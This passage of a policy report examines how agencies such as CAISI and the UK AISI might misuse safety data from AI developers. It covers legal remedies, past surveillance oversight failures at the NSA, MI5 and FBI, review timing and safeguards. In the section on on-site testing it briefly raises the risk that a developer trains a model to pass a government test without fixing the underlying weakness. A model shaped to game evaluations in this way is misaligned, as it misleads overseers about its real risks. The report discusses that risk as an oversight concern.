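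Within days, Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. A published CAISI assessment might have let outsiders judge Anthropic's claim that the centre had found Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong. But the halt may have made no difference here, because much of CAISI's published work by then was about Chinese models such as DeepSeek. Nothing in the reporting suggests that officials stopped the assessments to hide misuse.

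There were legitimate reasons for caution. A detailed assessment of a model that can break into networks may help attackers choose their tools, and the executive order told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to set up a classified process for measuring such abilities. The halt was only partial, as the Kimi K3 assessment shows. UK AISI was publishing test results for other Chinese models in July, so a government can release some findings without revealing all its secrets.

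Members of both parties objected. In June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let CAISI publish its research where possible. The five Democratic senators wrote on 3 August, mostly about how the government decides to restrict a model. Ten days later Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the commerce secretary to justify blocking the reports, removing the documents about testing agreements and ousting two of the centre's leaders, and gave him until 1 September to reply (Khanna, 2026). He also said that CAISI had reportedly dropped findings on propaganda and censorship from its latest evaluations of Chinese models, although the administration, in its own AI plan, had told it to study both.

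The letters drew attention to the halt but could not compel an answer, and in November the Associated Press still said the centre had stopped publishing its research. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The framework matters to a reviewer because it may contain the rules she should judge officials by.

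Congress could require CAISSI to publish, but a legal duty may not be enough. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office has stopped releasing its annual reports to the public even though the law requires it to put them online, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). A statute for CAISSI could instead let the centre's director publish without anyone's approval unless the commerce secretary gives Congress a signed, written reason for delay.

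### Remedies in American law

An official who breaks the Trade Secrets Act faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and loses their job. Only the Justice Department can prosecute. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a company cannot sue under the Act but can ask a court to stop an agency from making an unlawful disclosure, which helps only if the company learns of the plan in time.

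Companies are most likely to get a warning when a journalist or competitor requests their data under the Freedom of Information Act. The Supreme Court ruled in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) that the law's exemption for commercial information covers what a company keeps private, at least if the government has promised to protect it. A 1987 executive order requires agencies to warn the company before releasing information it has marked as confidential, so that it can object or sue. The order does not apply when an official passes the same information to another agency.

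A separate 2015 law exempts shared information about cyber threats, which could include flaws that an AI agent exploited. According to Byte Back (2026), Congress renewed the law early in 2026, but only until 30 September. A developer that wants to rely on it should check whether Congress has extended it again.

A company can claim damages under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which makes the government liable for some wrongs by its employees. The company must first submit a claim to the agency and allow six months for a response. In *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals v. FDA* (2005), a drug maker alleged that the Food and Drug Administration had put the company's manufacturing secrets on a public website. An appeals court let the case go ahead more than four years after the alleged disclosure. No court had yet decided whether the company was owed damages. The Act also excludes claims for interference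 with contracts, so it would do little for a company that lost customers because officials had spoken against it.

A developer that obtained a written promise may have a claim under the Constitution. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected that regulators could use its test data to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that this could amount to taking the company's property, for which the government must pay, but only for data submitted while the law guaranteed confidentiality. If the same reasoning applied to AI, a cover letter that an official had accepted could entitle the developer to substantial compensation.

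A company facing an improper enforcement case would rather stop the case than wait for compensation. It can ask the judge to exclude the incident record, but the judge may refuse even if the agency broke its own rules. In *United States v. Caceres* (1979), the Supreme Court let prosecutors use recordings that tax agents had made in violation of their agency's regulations. Export controls are even harder to challenge, because the 2018 law that authorises them exempts Commerce's decisions from the statute companies usually use to sue agencies. Anthropic could have argued in June that officials had violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers, but probably not that they had weighed the evidence badly.

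### Remedies in Britain and the European Union

Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal can order an intelligence agency to destroy records. It did so in 2015, after finding that GCHQ had kept Amnesty International's e-mails for longer than the agency's own rules allowed, but it awarded no compensation. The tribunal at first mistakenly identified an Egyptian human rights group as the victim, and corrected this nine days later. Campaigners had brought the case in 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks gave them a reason to suspect surveillance.

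AISI belongs to the science department, so a developer that objected to its handling of a model would normally have to sue in the High Court for breach of confidence. The court can forbid further use, order the return or destruction of files, and award damages. A duty of confidence can arise without a contract if the recipient should have known that the information was secret. The government's non-binding memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI could help show what AISI knew.

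In the EU, a company has about two months to ask the courts to annul a Commission decision and five years to claim damages. In the best-known damages case, Stanley Adams, an executive at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, gave the Commission evidence in 1973 that his employer was breaking competition rules. The Commission later gave the company copies of documents that helped it identify him, and Swiss police arrested him at the end of 1974. In 1985, almost 11 years after the arrest, the European Court of Justice ruled that the Commission was liable because it had not warned Adams after learning that Roche planned to pursue him. The court halved his damages because he had also been careless.

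The court strengthened the right to a warning a year later, when the chemical company AKZO complained that the Commission had given its confidential documents to a competitor. The court annulled the decision to hand them over, although the competitor already had them, and held that the Commission must give a company the chance to go to court before disclosing such material.

### Harm that a remedy can't undo

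An agency can delete a file, restore a contract or withdraw a penalty. Deletion has to cover anything made from the data as well as the original. If CAISI sent a company's transcripts to a contractor and the contractor used them to train a model, deleting the transcripts would leave some of their contents in the model. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, the developer of a photo app, delete the algorithms it had built with users' pictures. A reviewer could recommend that an agency's contractor be required to do the same.

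Withdrawing a penalty may not undo all the damage. Commerce lifted its controls on Mythos and Fable after 18 days, but any customer who had switched suppliers by then had no obligation to come back. The five senators warned that sudden interruptions could lead companies and governments to adopt Chinese models. Their warning was a prediction, but a company seeking compensation would have to prove actual losses.

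A leaked attack method can't be made secret again, so the useful response is to tell the owner of the vulnerable system quickly. Once the owner repairs the flaw, the method no longer works there. A leaked account of how a company trains its models is worse because no equivalent repair exists.

Some misuses have no legal remedy. If an official on the Super Intelligence Force reads an incident report and becomes less willing to buy from the company, no written rule forbids it and there may be no document to show a court. A hospital abroad that suffers because the NSA kept a software flaw secret can't sue under the Tort Claims Act, which excludes claims arising in foreign countries. An American hospital would face a different obstacle. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to surveillance because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government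 was certain to intercept their messages. People who suspect that an agency has used a secret flaw against them would have similar trouble proving it, and the government could also refuse to produce evidence by claiming it was a state secret.

### Checking that the agency acted

Most reviewers can only recommend changes, so a finding may achieve nothing unless someone follows up. The GAO publishes the status of each recommendation and marks it as implemented only after its own staff have checked. It normally waits four years before counting how many were implemented. By that measure, agencies implemented about three-quarters of its recommendations in the early 2020s, slightly below its target of 80 percent. Inspectors general list unfinished recommendations in their regular reports to Congress, and since 2019 agencies have had to explain in their annual budget requests what they have done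 about older recommendations.

Four years is too long to act on a recommendation about safety data. Four years ago OpenAI had just released ChatGPT, and a recommendation about handling reports on that model would be of little use today. A reviewer could set shorter deadlines that match the danger, such as a week to remove someone's access, a month to delete copies and six months to change a system.

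The GAO's percentage also counts every recommendation equally. Suppose a reviewer makes ten recommendations to the State Department. If the department carries out nine easy ones, such as training staff and redesigning a form, but refuses to stop sending incident reports to prosecutors, it has carried out 90 percent of the recommendations and kept the practice that caused the complaint. The reviewer should say in advance which recommendations matter most and report on those separately.

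The October guidance advises companies to check that their new controls would have caught the original incident, for instance by replaying what the agent did, as National Law Review explains. A reviewer can test an agency's repairs in the same way. If an official sent the visa report to a prosecutor by e-mail, the reviewer can have a colleague try to send a harmless test file the same way. She should close the recommendation only if the system blocks the message or asks for approval, and should repeat the test a year later.

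The table gives the most promising remedy for each misuse. The delays run from the discovery of the misuse and are rough estimates, based where possible on the cases and deadlines above.

| Misuse | Available remedy | Who can invoke it | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | Prosecution of the official | Justice Department | A year or more |
| | Damages | Developer, or a third party that can prove loss | At least six months in the US before it can sue, then years |
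| Improper enforcement | Exclusion of the record or dismissal of the case | Developer, through the judge | Months, with no certainty of success in the US |
| | Annulment of a Commission decision | Developer, within about two months | Usually more than a year |
| Political or commercial pressure | Protest over a contract award | A losing bidder, through the GAO | About 100 days |
| | Constitutional claim | Developer | Weeks for a temporary order, years for a final one |
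| Offensive use of a vulnerability | Disclosure to the software's maker | The agencies themselves, sometimes under pressure from Congress | Up to a year, until the next annual reconsideration, or never |
| Onward transfer | Deletion of the copies | Agency head, on a reviewer's recommendation | Weeks, if the agency agrees |
| | Order to destroy records | In Britain, the tribunal or the High Court, after a complaint | Up to two years |

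## What past reviews caught, what they missed and how long it took

Someone has to discover misuse before anyone can seek a remedy, and in the best-known national security cases of the past twenty years, discovery took a long time. Most of those cases concern personal data that agencies gathered for surveillance. The exception, a 2015 law under which American companies voluntarily share information about cyberattacks, is the closest precedent for safety data.

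### The NSA's alert list

In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court first let the NSA collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed who had called whom and when, but not what anyone said. Almost all belonged to people nobody suspected of anything, so the court let analysts search the records only with a phone number that they had specific, reasonable grounds to link to a terrorist group.

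The NSA also kept an alert list of phone numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. Each day a computer compared the list with the newest call records and alerted the analysts to any matches. The NSA applied the court's test only after a match, before anyone investigated the number further. But comparing a number with the records searches them, and most of the numbers on the list had never passed the test. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009) of 2 March reports that 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list met the test on 15 January that year.

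The judges had not objected because the NSA had misinformed them. In its first report to the court, in August 2006, the agency wrote that every foreign number on the list had passed the test. An agency lawyer had drafted the passage and asked colleagues to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true", but nobody corrected it. The NSA repeated much the same description in every report until December 2008.

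The NSA's director later said that the agency's lawyers and technical staff had understood the same terms differently, and that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system. Some staff apparently believed the condition covered only records already stored in certain databases. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity", since the NSA chose when to archive a record and could have avoided the condition by waiting to archive it.

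Justice Department lawyers uncovered the problem by following up on an NSA briefing about the programme that they attended in January 2009. The department later told the court that they had e-mailed the agency the same day to check that they had understood how the list worked. Government lawyers conceded in the department's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009) that the NSA's descriptions had been inaccurate. The court heard of the breach on 15 January, almost 32 months after the collection began.

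The NSA had other breaches besides the alert list. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts unknowingly searched the call records using 2,373 numbers that nobody had checked against the test. The NSA retrained them and changed the software so that analysts had to switch on access to the records. One analyst never installed the new version. Two others, who apparently had it, searched with 280 unapproved numbers between December and January. In February 2009 an engineering review found a second automated tool that had been searching with unapproved numbers since May 2006.

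Walton concluded that the court's safeguards had "never functioned effectively". He let the NSA keep collecting records but barred analysts from searching them unless the court approved each request. If someone's life was in imminent danger, the NSA could search without approval but had to tell the court by five o'clock on the next business day. He also refused to accept new software as proof that the NSA had solved the problem, and ordered officials to swear that they had tested each fix successfully. In September 2009, after the NSA had completed its review, the court lifted the requirement for case-by-case approval.

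The court had more power over the NSA than any reviewer has over an agency that holds safety data, and it received regular reports. It still misunderstood the system for more than two years because the people who wrote the reports misunderstood it too. A reviewer of CAISI should therefore ask which programs read a developer's files automatically, as well as which people open them.

### MI5's stored data and its evidence about Agent X

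Warrants allow MI5, Britain's domestic security agency, to hold large sets of personal and communications data. The law requires it to limit copying and to delete material it no longer needs, and ministers may issue the warrants only if they are satisfied that those safeguards exist.

From late 2014, at least one of MI5's computer systems lacked proper arrangements for reviewing and deleting data, according to *Investigatory Powers Tribunal accepts MI5 and Home Secretaries unlawfully issued bulk surveillance* (2023), a barristers' summary from Brick Court Chambers. MI5 therefore held large amounts of data unlawfully, and the warrants that home secretaries continued to sign were also unlawful because the safeguards they relied on did not exist.

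MI5 told the Investigatory Powers Commissioner about the problem in early 2019, more than four years after it began. The public learned of it that year through a lawsuit by Liberty, a human rights group. The Digital Freedom Fund, which supports such lawsuits, says that some people in MI5 had known about the legal risk for years and hidden it. According to 11KBW (2023), a barristers' chambers, MI5 later conceded that it should have told the commissioner's office about its breaches between 2016 and 2019. Regular inspections during those years had not found the problem.

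The commissioner responded by demanding more assurance than usual before his office approved further warrants. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled in January 2023 that MI5 and successive home secretaries had acted unlawfully. Privacy International, one of the groups that won the case, went further in *Landmark ruling exposes years of rule breaking by MI5* (2023), accusing the home secretaries of ignoring signs of the breach.

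The case also cast doubt on earlier rulings, because the judges had examined MI5's rules without knowing that one of its systems didn't follow them. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal found that MI5 had breached its duty of candour, which obliges a public body to give a court full and accurate information. Privacy International then asked the tribunal to reopen judgments from 2016 and 2018 on the same kinds of data, and to find that MI5's arrangements had been unlawful until 2019.

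Another MI5 assurance proved false in the case of a man known in court as X. In 2022 the government asked the High Court to stop the BBC from identifying him in a planned report that he was an MI5 agent who had abused his partner. MI5's policy is neither to confirm nor to deny who works for it, and a senior officer testified that the service had kept to that policy in its dealings with the BBC.

The evidence was false, because in 2020 another MI5 officer had told a BBC reporter that X was an agent while trying to persuade him to drop the story. The reporter had kept records of the conversations, so the BBC could disprove the evidence in early 2025, about three years after MI5 gave it. MI5 apologised. In July 2025 the High Court ruled that it could not rely on MI5's internal inquiry or on a second inquiry by a former senior government lawyer, and called for a new investigation.

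The judges had no independent way to check the officer's statement, and the other party to the conversation showed that it was false. Developers should therefore keep their own records of what officials tell them. If an official phones Anthropic and promises that only the State Department will read the visa report, for example, someone at the company should write down the time, the caller's name and the promise.

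### The FBI's national security letters

A national security letter lets the FBI demand phone, bank or credit records from a company without a judge's approval. A senior official must certify that the records are relevant to a national security investigation. The FBI must also report possible violations, which can then be passed to an oversight board that advises the president. The Patriot Act of 2001 made the letters much easier to use.

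When Congress renewed the Patriot Act in 2006, it insisted on detailed information about how the FBI used national security letters (Dorf, 2007, *The FBI's Misuse of National Security Letters Reveals the Often-False Dichotomy*). It told the Justice Department's inspector general to examine the letters from 2003 to 2005 first, and those from 2006 in a second report. Congress ordered the review over the Bush administration's objections, according to *Frequent Errors In FBI's Secret Records Requests*, a press account from March 2007.

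DOJ OIG's *Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of National Security Letters* (2007) examined 77 investigation files and 293 letters at four FBI field offices and described 22 possible violations that the FBI had not reported. The FBI had identified only 26 nationwide in the same three years. Federation of American Scientists' *FBI Committed Numerous Violations in Info Requests* lists some of the inspector general's findings, including records that the law did not allow the FBI to collect and records about people who were not properly under investigation. The inspector general described serious misuse but no criminal misconduct.

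His staff found about 17 percent more letters in the files than in the database from which the FBI reported to Congress. They also learned of more than 700 "exigent letters", in which FBI staff asked phone companies for records immediately. The letters usually claimed an emergency and promised that a subpoena would follow, but in several cases there was no emergency.

The ACLU (2007) complained that the inspector general had read only a tiny sample of the letters and that there were many more abuses than he had found. The FBI then checked about a tenth of its national security files across all its field offices. It found possible violations in roughly 9 percent of the letters, compared with 7.5 percent in the inspector general's sample. The ACLU was right that there were many more to find, but the small sample had given a fair idea of how common they were.

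The earliest exigent letters dated from 2003, so four years passed before the inspector general reported on them. The record of the hearing that followed, the House Judiciary Committee's *Inspector General's Independent Report on the FBI's Use of National Security Letters*, includes a New York Times article in which a lawyer said an FBI official had warned the bureau two years earlier.

The FBI acted quickly once the findings were about to become public. The attorney general learned of them three weeks before publication, and by then the FBI had stopped using exigent letters in national security cases. It later set up a compliance office and a computer system to issue and track national security letters, and Justice Department lawyers began to audit field offices. A year after publication, the DOJ OIG reported on the national security letters issued in 2006 and assessed these measures. DOJ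 OIG's *Review of the FBI Use of Exigent Letters and Other Requests* (2010) examined which senior officials were responsible.

This review found the problems and changed the FBI's conduct. Congress had set the subject and the years to be covered, so nobody at the Justice Department could narrow them, and the inspector general read the letters instead of relying on the FBI's figures. Congress had also ordered him to do a follow-up review. But the review came too late to help some people. FBI staff had used an exigent letter in 2004 to get phone records of American newspaper reporters in Indonesia, and the FBI's director did not apologise to their editors until 2008.

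### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The 2015 Act encourages companies to tell the government about hackers' methods and software flaws. It calls this information "cyber threat indicators". For example, a bank might send the internet address of a server that attacked it, and the government could pass the address to other banks so that they could block it. (People often call the law CISA 2015, although the agency called CISA did not exist until 2018.)

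The Act protects companies that share information under its terms, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025). They are not liable for monitoring their own systems or for disclosing personal information related to a threat, and they can share with one another without breaking competition law. They keep legal privilege and trade secret protection for what they share, and the public can't obtain it through freedom of information requests.

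The government accepts limits on how it may use the information in return for companies sharing it. Agencies may use it to deal with cyber threats and for a few other purposes, such as preventing deaths or prosecuting certain offences, including espionage and identity fraud. The U.S. Code bars federal and state agencies from using it to regulate a company's lawful activities or to bring an enforcement case over them. Regulators may still use it when they write cybersecurity rules for information systems.

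The word "lawful" could matter a great deal to an AI developer. The ban protects a bank's ordinary business if the bank reports that criminals attacked it, but if OpenAI reports that its own agents broke into Hugging Face, a prosecutor could argue that the break-in was not a lawful activity and that the ban doesn't apply. The Act would also cover only part of such a report. Details of the flaws the agents used would probably count as indicators, but an account of what OpenAI's engineers knew beforehand probably would not.

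Inspectors general from six departments and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence must report jointly to Congress every two years on how agencies handle cyber threat information shared under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. Their findings have mostly been reassuring. In 2019 they faulted only the Pentagon, where none of four components, including the NSA, had fully carried out the Act's requirements, according to MeriTalk's *DoD IG Chides Agency on CISA Cyber Threat Sharing Steps*. They made no recommendations in the *Unclassified Joint Report on the Implementation of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2021) or in the latest report, published in December 2025.

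In that latest report, the Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), the reviewers concluded that all seven agencies had used and shared the information appropriately in 2023 and 2024. Their standard was fairly low. They counted sharing as appropriate if the recipients had the right security clearance and the information did not identify individuals, and use as appropriate if it served to counter a threat. They did not describe any check on whether a regulator had used a company's information against it, and Congress had not required them to assess this.

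Much of the evidence came from the agencies. Officials at all seven said that the sharing had not harmed anyone's privacy, and the reviewers concluded that no steps were needed to reduce harm. The reviewers interviewed officials and tested examples "as needed", but did not say how many they tested.

Congress asked for one figure on how agencies used the information for a purpose other than defence, the number of prosecutions that relied on it. Justice Department officials said they do not count these cases, because the evidence in a case may come from many sources. Senior prosecutors said they could not recall any. There may well have been none, but the law was almost ten years old and nobody had kept the record its reviewers needed.

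The reviews were better at measuring how much information companies and agencies shared, mainly through a free automated system that CISA runs. The figures come from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

| Year | Indicators shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12,041,366 | 304 |
| 2021 | 9,888,099 | 150 |
| 2022 | 809,844 | 135 |
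| 2023 | 1,052,596 | 88 |
| 2024 | 10,281,582 | 105 |

In September 2024, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported the 93 percent fall in shared indicators between 2020 and 2022. According to The Record, the fall happened largely because one federal agency stopped sharing over unspecified security concerns. The inspector general also blamed CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep participants. The recovery in 2024 was fragile because it too depended on one participant, a company that joined that March and supplied more than four-fifths of the indicators in each of the two main collections.

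These reports were out of date when they appeared. In August 2022, DHS OIG (2022) correctly reported that the numbers of federal and other participants had each grown by more than a tenth between 2019 and 2020. Half of the participants then left in 2021, but a member of Congress who read the report would have thought the programme was thriving.

Fear of the government may explain some of the departures, though the evidence is thin. In 2025 the inspector general asked 135 participants for their views, and ten replied. The Justice Department told the joint reviewers that some companies still believe cooperating with law enforcement could lead to trouble with regulators. The Act had forbidden most regulatory uses of shared data since 2015, so a written limit may not be enough to reassure a company that can't see whether officials obey it.

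Companies also cannot be sure the limit will last. The Act expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it in November until 30 January 2026, and it then lapsed again for a few days. Trump signed the next extension on 3 February. It ran until September and applied retroactively to the original expiry date, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). Companies that had shared information during the gaps gained protection, but they could not have known they would when they shared it. Information that agencies received while the Act was in force remains subject to its limits even if the Act expires.

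The latest stopgap keeps the Act in force until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act to 2035 and add a definition of AI (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, 2026). But by mid-November the two chambers had not agreed on the bill, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes its future as uncertain because of disputes over defence spending and Iran.

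Industry groups say in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) that Gold Eagle, the Treasury's new clearinghouse for software flaws, depends on the protections in the cyber information-sharing law. An AI developer that reports flaws to Gold Eagle would need to know whether the law is in force when it does so.

### How long detection took

The lags in this table run from the start of the breach until an outside reviewer or court learned of it.

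| Case | Breach began | Reviewer or court learned | Lag | Who raised it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA alert list | May 2006 | January 2009 | 32 months | Justice Department lawyers | Court approved searches case by case until September 2009 |
| MI5 data storage | Late 2014 | Early 2019 | More than 4 years | MI5 | Stricter scrutiny of warrants; tribunal ruling in 2023 |
| MI5 evidence about X | 2022 | Early 2025 | About 3 years | BBC | Apology; court called for a new inquiry |
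| FBI national security letters | 2003 | March 2007 | Up to 4 years | Inspector general, on Congress's orders | Exigent letters ended; new compliance office and audits |
| 2015 Act | No misuse found in 2023–24 | Report came out in December 2025 | 1 to 3 years for any misuse in that period | Inspectors general, on schedule | No recommendations |

The table probably makes review look faster than it is, because it can include only breaches that somebody found. A misuse that has stayed secret since 2010 already has a longer lag than any breach in the table.

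Independent reviewers also found fewer of the breaches than one might expect. An inspector general opened the files in only one of the cases with a known breach, and an FBI official had reportedly raised the alarm before him. The other breaches came to light through lawyers who thought to ask a question, an agency that chose to disclose its own, and a reporter who kept records. A body that reviews the use of safety data should make it easy for people like these to contact it, since it is unlikely to find every breach itself.

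### Six limits, and cases where reviewers got past them

The most damaging limit on these reviews is that reviewers depend on what the agency tells them. The surveillance court relied on the NSA's reports, the commissioner waited for MI5 to come forward, and the inspectors general accepted officials' statements about the 2015 Act. The inspector general who reviewed the FBI letters avoided this by reading original files, but that takes staff and time, and the team could cover only four field offices. A review of CAISSI would be easier because the centre is small. The reviewer could read every file about one developer's model and compare them with the centre's own summary.

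Uses that nobody logs are harder to review. The 31 NSA analysts could not have reported searches they didn't know they were making, and FBI staff also ran unlogged searches of Section 702 data through a filter. Reviewers of the FBI letters found the gap by comparing the FBI's database with its paper files. Each letter had also gone to a company, so someone outside the FBI knew of it. When officials use safety data, often no one outside the government would know. For example, Anthropic would receive no sign that an official had reread its incident report before a contract meeting.

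Delay varies more than the table suggests. The NSA began making unapproved searches around 10 December 2008, and the court heard about them on 26 January 2009, about 47 days later. By then the agency was looking for breaches and had to account for them to an angry judge. The alert list, which nobody was examining, had taken 32 months to be reported. An agency may be able to detect misuse within weeks if it is already looking, but in these cases it started looking only after an earlier failure.

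Walton's order stayed secret until September 2013, after Edward Snowden had revealed the programme. For more than four years, the people whose records the NSA had searched could not complain, and most of the public could not ask their representatives to act. The order still worked because the judge could bind the NSA without public support. Reviewers who can only recommend changes need publicity more. The inspector general published an unclassified version of his 2007 report on the FBI, and Congress held hearings within days. The government removed some of the redactions in 2016, after the New York Times sued. If CAISSI's reviewer can't give orders, she should draft the public version from the start.

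Some reviews are too narrow. Walton's main concern was whether the NSA had followed the court's conditions. He did press the government on whether the programme was worth it, and officials replied that in nearly three years it had produced 275 reports to the FBI and contributed to three new preliminary investigations. He wrote that opening a preliminary investigation did not seem particularly significant by itself, but he let the collection continue, largely because officials said it was vital. In 2014 the US privacy board, which had a broader remit, concluded that the law did not authorise the programme. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection the next year.

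The inspectors general who review the 2015 Act answer questions that Congress listed in 2015. The list omits the question that matters most for safety data, which is whether companies would still volunteer information if they knew how agencies used it. The inspectors general did ask about barriers to sharing, and in response the Justice Department mentioned companies' fear of regulators, so a broad question can turn up facts that a narrow one would miss.

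Finally, a review can't reverse some kinds of harm. The FBI removed the reporters' phone records from its database, but it could not undo what people had already learned from them about the reporters' sources. The review did help people whose records the FBI would otherwise have demanded with later exigent letters, because the harm came from a practice that the FBI repeated hundreds of times. Misuse of safety data may not follow that pattern. A review could stop an agency from regularly copying evaluation results to its contracting office, but if one official sold an incident report to a foreign government, a review could only help prevent another sale.

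Reviewers can reduce all of these limits except the last. Better access makes them less dependent on self-reporting, although the FBI's dispute with its inspector general shows that agencies may resist giving it. A broader remit lets them ask wider questions, but usually only the legislature can grant one.

### A two-year cycle and new AI models

A scheduled review has a delay that anyone can calculate in advance. Suppose that officials are equally likely to misuse data on any day of the period under review. On average, a misuse then happens halfway through the period, so the average lag is half the length of the period plus the time that reviewers take to publish. The latest joint report on the 2015 Act covered 24 months and came out about 12 months after they ended:

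average lag = 24 ÷ 2 + 12 = 24 months

A misuse on the first day of the period would have waited about 36 months. The table compares this schedule with three others.

| Period covered | Time to publish | Average lag | Longest lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
| 24 months | 3 months | 15 months | 27 months |
| 3 months | 1 month | 2.5 months | 4 months |

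Reviewing every year instead of every two years would cut the average lag by six months. Publishing three months after the review period ends, instead of twelve, would cut it by another nine months. Reviewers of the 2015 Act spent at least seven months on fieldwork and then had to combine the work of seven offices, so a single body reviewing one kind of data should be able to report sooner.

By the time a review reports a misuse of safety data, the developer may have replaced the model concerned. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If an official had misused the results that December, and a joint review like the one for the 2015 Act had covered them, the review would have reported in December 2025. Anthropic had by then released Claude 3.7 in February and Claude 4 in May. If a developer replaces its leading model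 every six months, a misuse that takes the average 24 months to come to light will be reported four models later.

A late review can still be useful because some information stays sensitive after the model is obsolete. A developer's training methods may still be valuable two years later, and a hospital may still be using software with a flaw that the old model found. A late review can also correct how officials handle results, since those who mishandled them for one model would probably do the same with the next. But it can't help a company that lost a contract over the old model, because the agency will have bought something else.

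In June 2026, Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic's models and lifted them within the month, faster than any review schedule in the table. On their present cycle, the inspectors general would report on 2026 in December 2027. A quarterly review with a month for writing would have reported at the end of July, a month after Anthropic's customers regained access to the models.

Congress could instead require a review to start whenever an agency restricts a model whose developer has given the government safety data. After a letter like Lutnick's, officials would have to preserve their messages the same day and let a reviewer read CAISI's test results within a week. The reviewer probably could not have finished her report before Commerce lifted the controls, but she might have found out whether anyone who made the decision had read the results.

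## Add controls before and during use

A review a year later can't undo the leak of an incident report or make an official forget what it said. Agencies therefore need some controls that work before the data is transferred or while staff are using it. The table pairs each limit of later review with an earlier control that partly makes up for it.

| Limit of later review | Earlier control | Main cost |
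|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's remit is narrow, and she often has no rule to judge by | Written purpose limits | Good uses that nobody foresaw need fresh permission |
| Some harm is permanent | Approval for any new use or onward transfer | Delay, and staff to decide |
| She depends on the agency's own account | Inspection on the developer's premises | The developer can watch the tests |
| Some uses leave no entry in a log | Separation of testers from enforcement and offensive units | Scarce experts can do only one job |
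| Secrecy keeps people from complaining | Automatic notice to the developer | A warning to a company under investigation |
| Reviews take years, and the data stays exposed meanwhile | Deletion dates | Lost evidence |

### How the six controls work

A purpose limit can be two sentences in the sharing agreement:

> The Centre may use the Developer's information to test the Developer's models for national security risks and to help repair those models. It may not use the information in a case against the Developer, in a contract decision or in an operation against anyone's systems.

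With this clause, a reviewer would not have to decide whether a contract dispute counts as national security testing. The clause is easy to write, but it has gaps. For example, if CAISSI's tests found a flaw in hospital software, the clause would not cover a warning to the hospital.

Someone, preferably outside the agency, therefore has to be able to approve uses that the clause omits. For an onward transfer, the approver would ask who will receive the data, why they need it and whether a summary would do. The Netherlands has a weaker check for some intercepted data. Before its intelligence services can share that data with a foreign service, they must notify a supervisory committee, the CTIVD, and wait five days. The committee can advise the minister against the transfer but can't stop it. CTIVD (2025) calls this illogical, since the committee's rulings on other powers in the same law are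 binding. It also points out that national supervisors can't investigate what happens to data abroad and aren't allowed to discuss it with one another. If AISI sent a developer's results to CAISI, British reviewers would similarly have little real influence once the file left.

An approval requirement covers only the transfers that officials think to submit. CTIVD's *Jaarverslag 2025* reports that the Dutch domestic intelligence service, the AIVD, once unlawfully passed personal data by word of mouth to the national counterterrorism coordinator's office and made a record of it only four years later. CTIVD, the oversight committee, has direct access to the AIVD's systems and can question its staff under oath, but neither power helps much with a conversation that nobody has written down.

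To limit the number of copies of a model, CAISSI's testers would work at the developer's offices or through its servers and leave with only their findings. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that October guidance from US agencies asks developers to watch closely for channels through which someone could copy a model's weights or run the model unmonitored. A copy on an agency's computers creates both risks for the developer. Testing on the developer's servers also leaves a log that agency staff can't edit. But the company would see what the government was testing for, and might train the model to pass that test without fixing the underlying weakness. Classified tests would still have to run on government computers.

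Separation limits the use of information that people remember. An analyst who has read a company's evaluation results would not work on enforcement, contracts or hacking operations involving that company, perhaps for a year afterwards, and would report to different managers from the staff who do that work. Investment banks use similar barriers between staff who advise companies and staff who trade their shares. The NSA would find this difficult because it both receives incident reports and breaks into foreign networks. The rule would also burden any agency with only a few people who understand frontier models.

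Whenever an official recorded a new use or transfer in the register of copies, the system would automatically e-mail the developer a notice giving the agency's name, the purpose and the date. The developer knows what it agreed to, so it could spot a breach within days. The system should also send the notice to the reviewer, in case the developer does not report a breach. In a genuine investigation, the approver could postpone the notice for 90 days at a time. This control would not help the university with the flawed server unless the developer or the agency passed the notice on.

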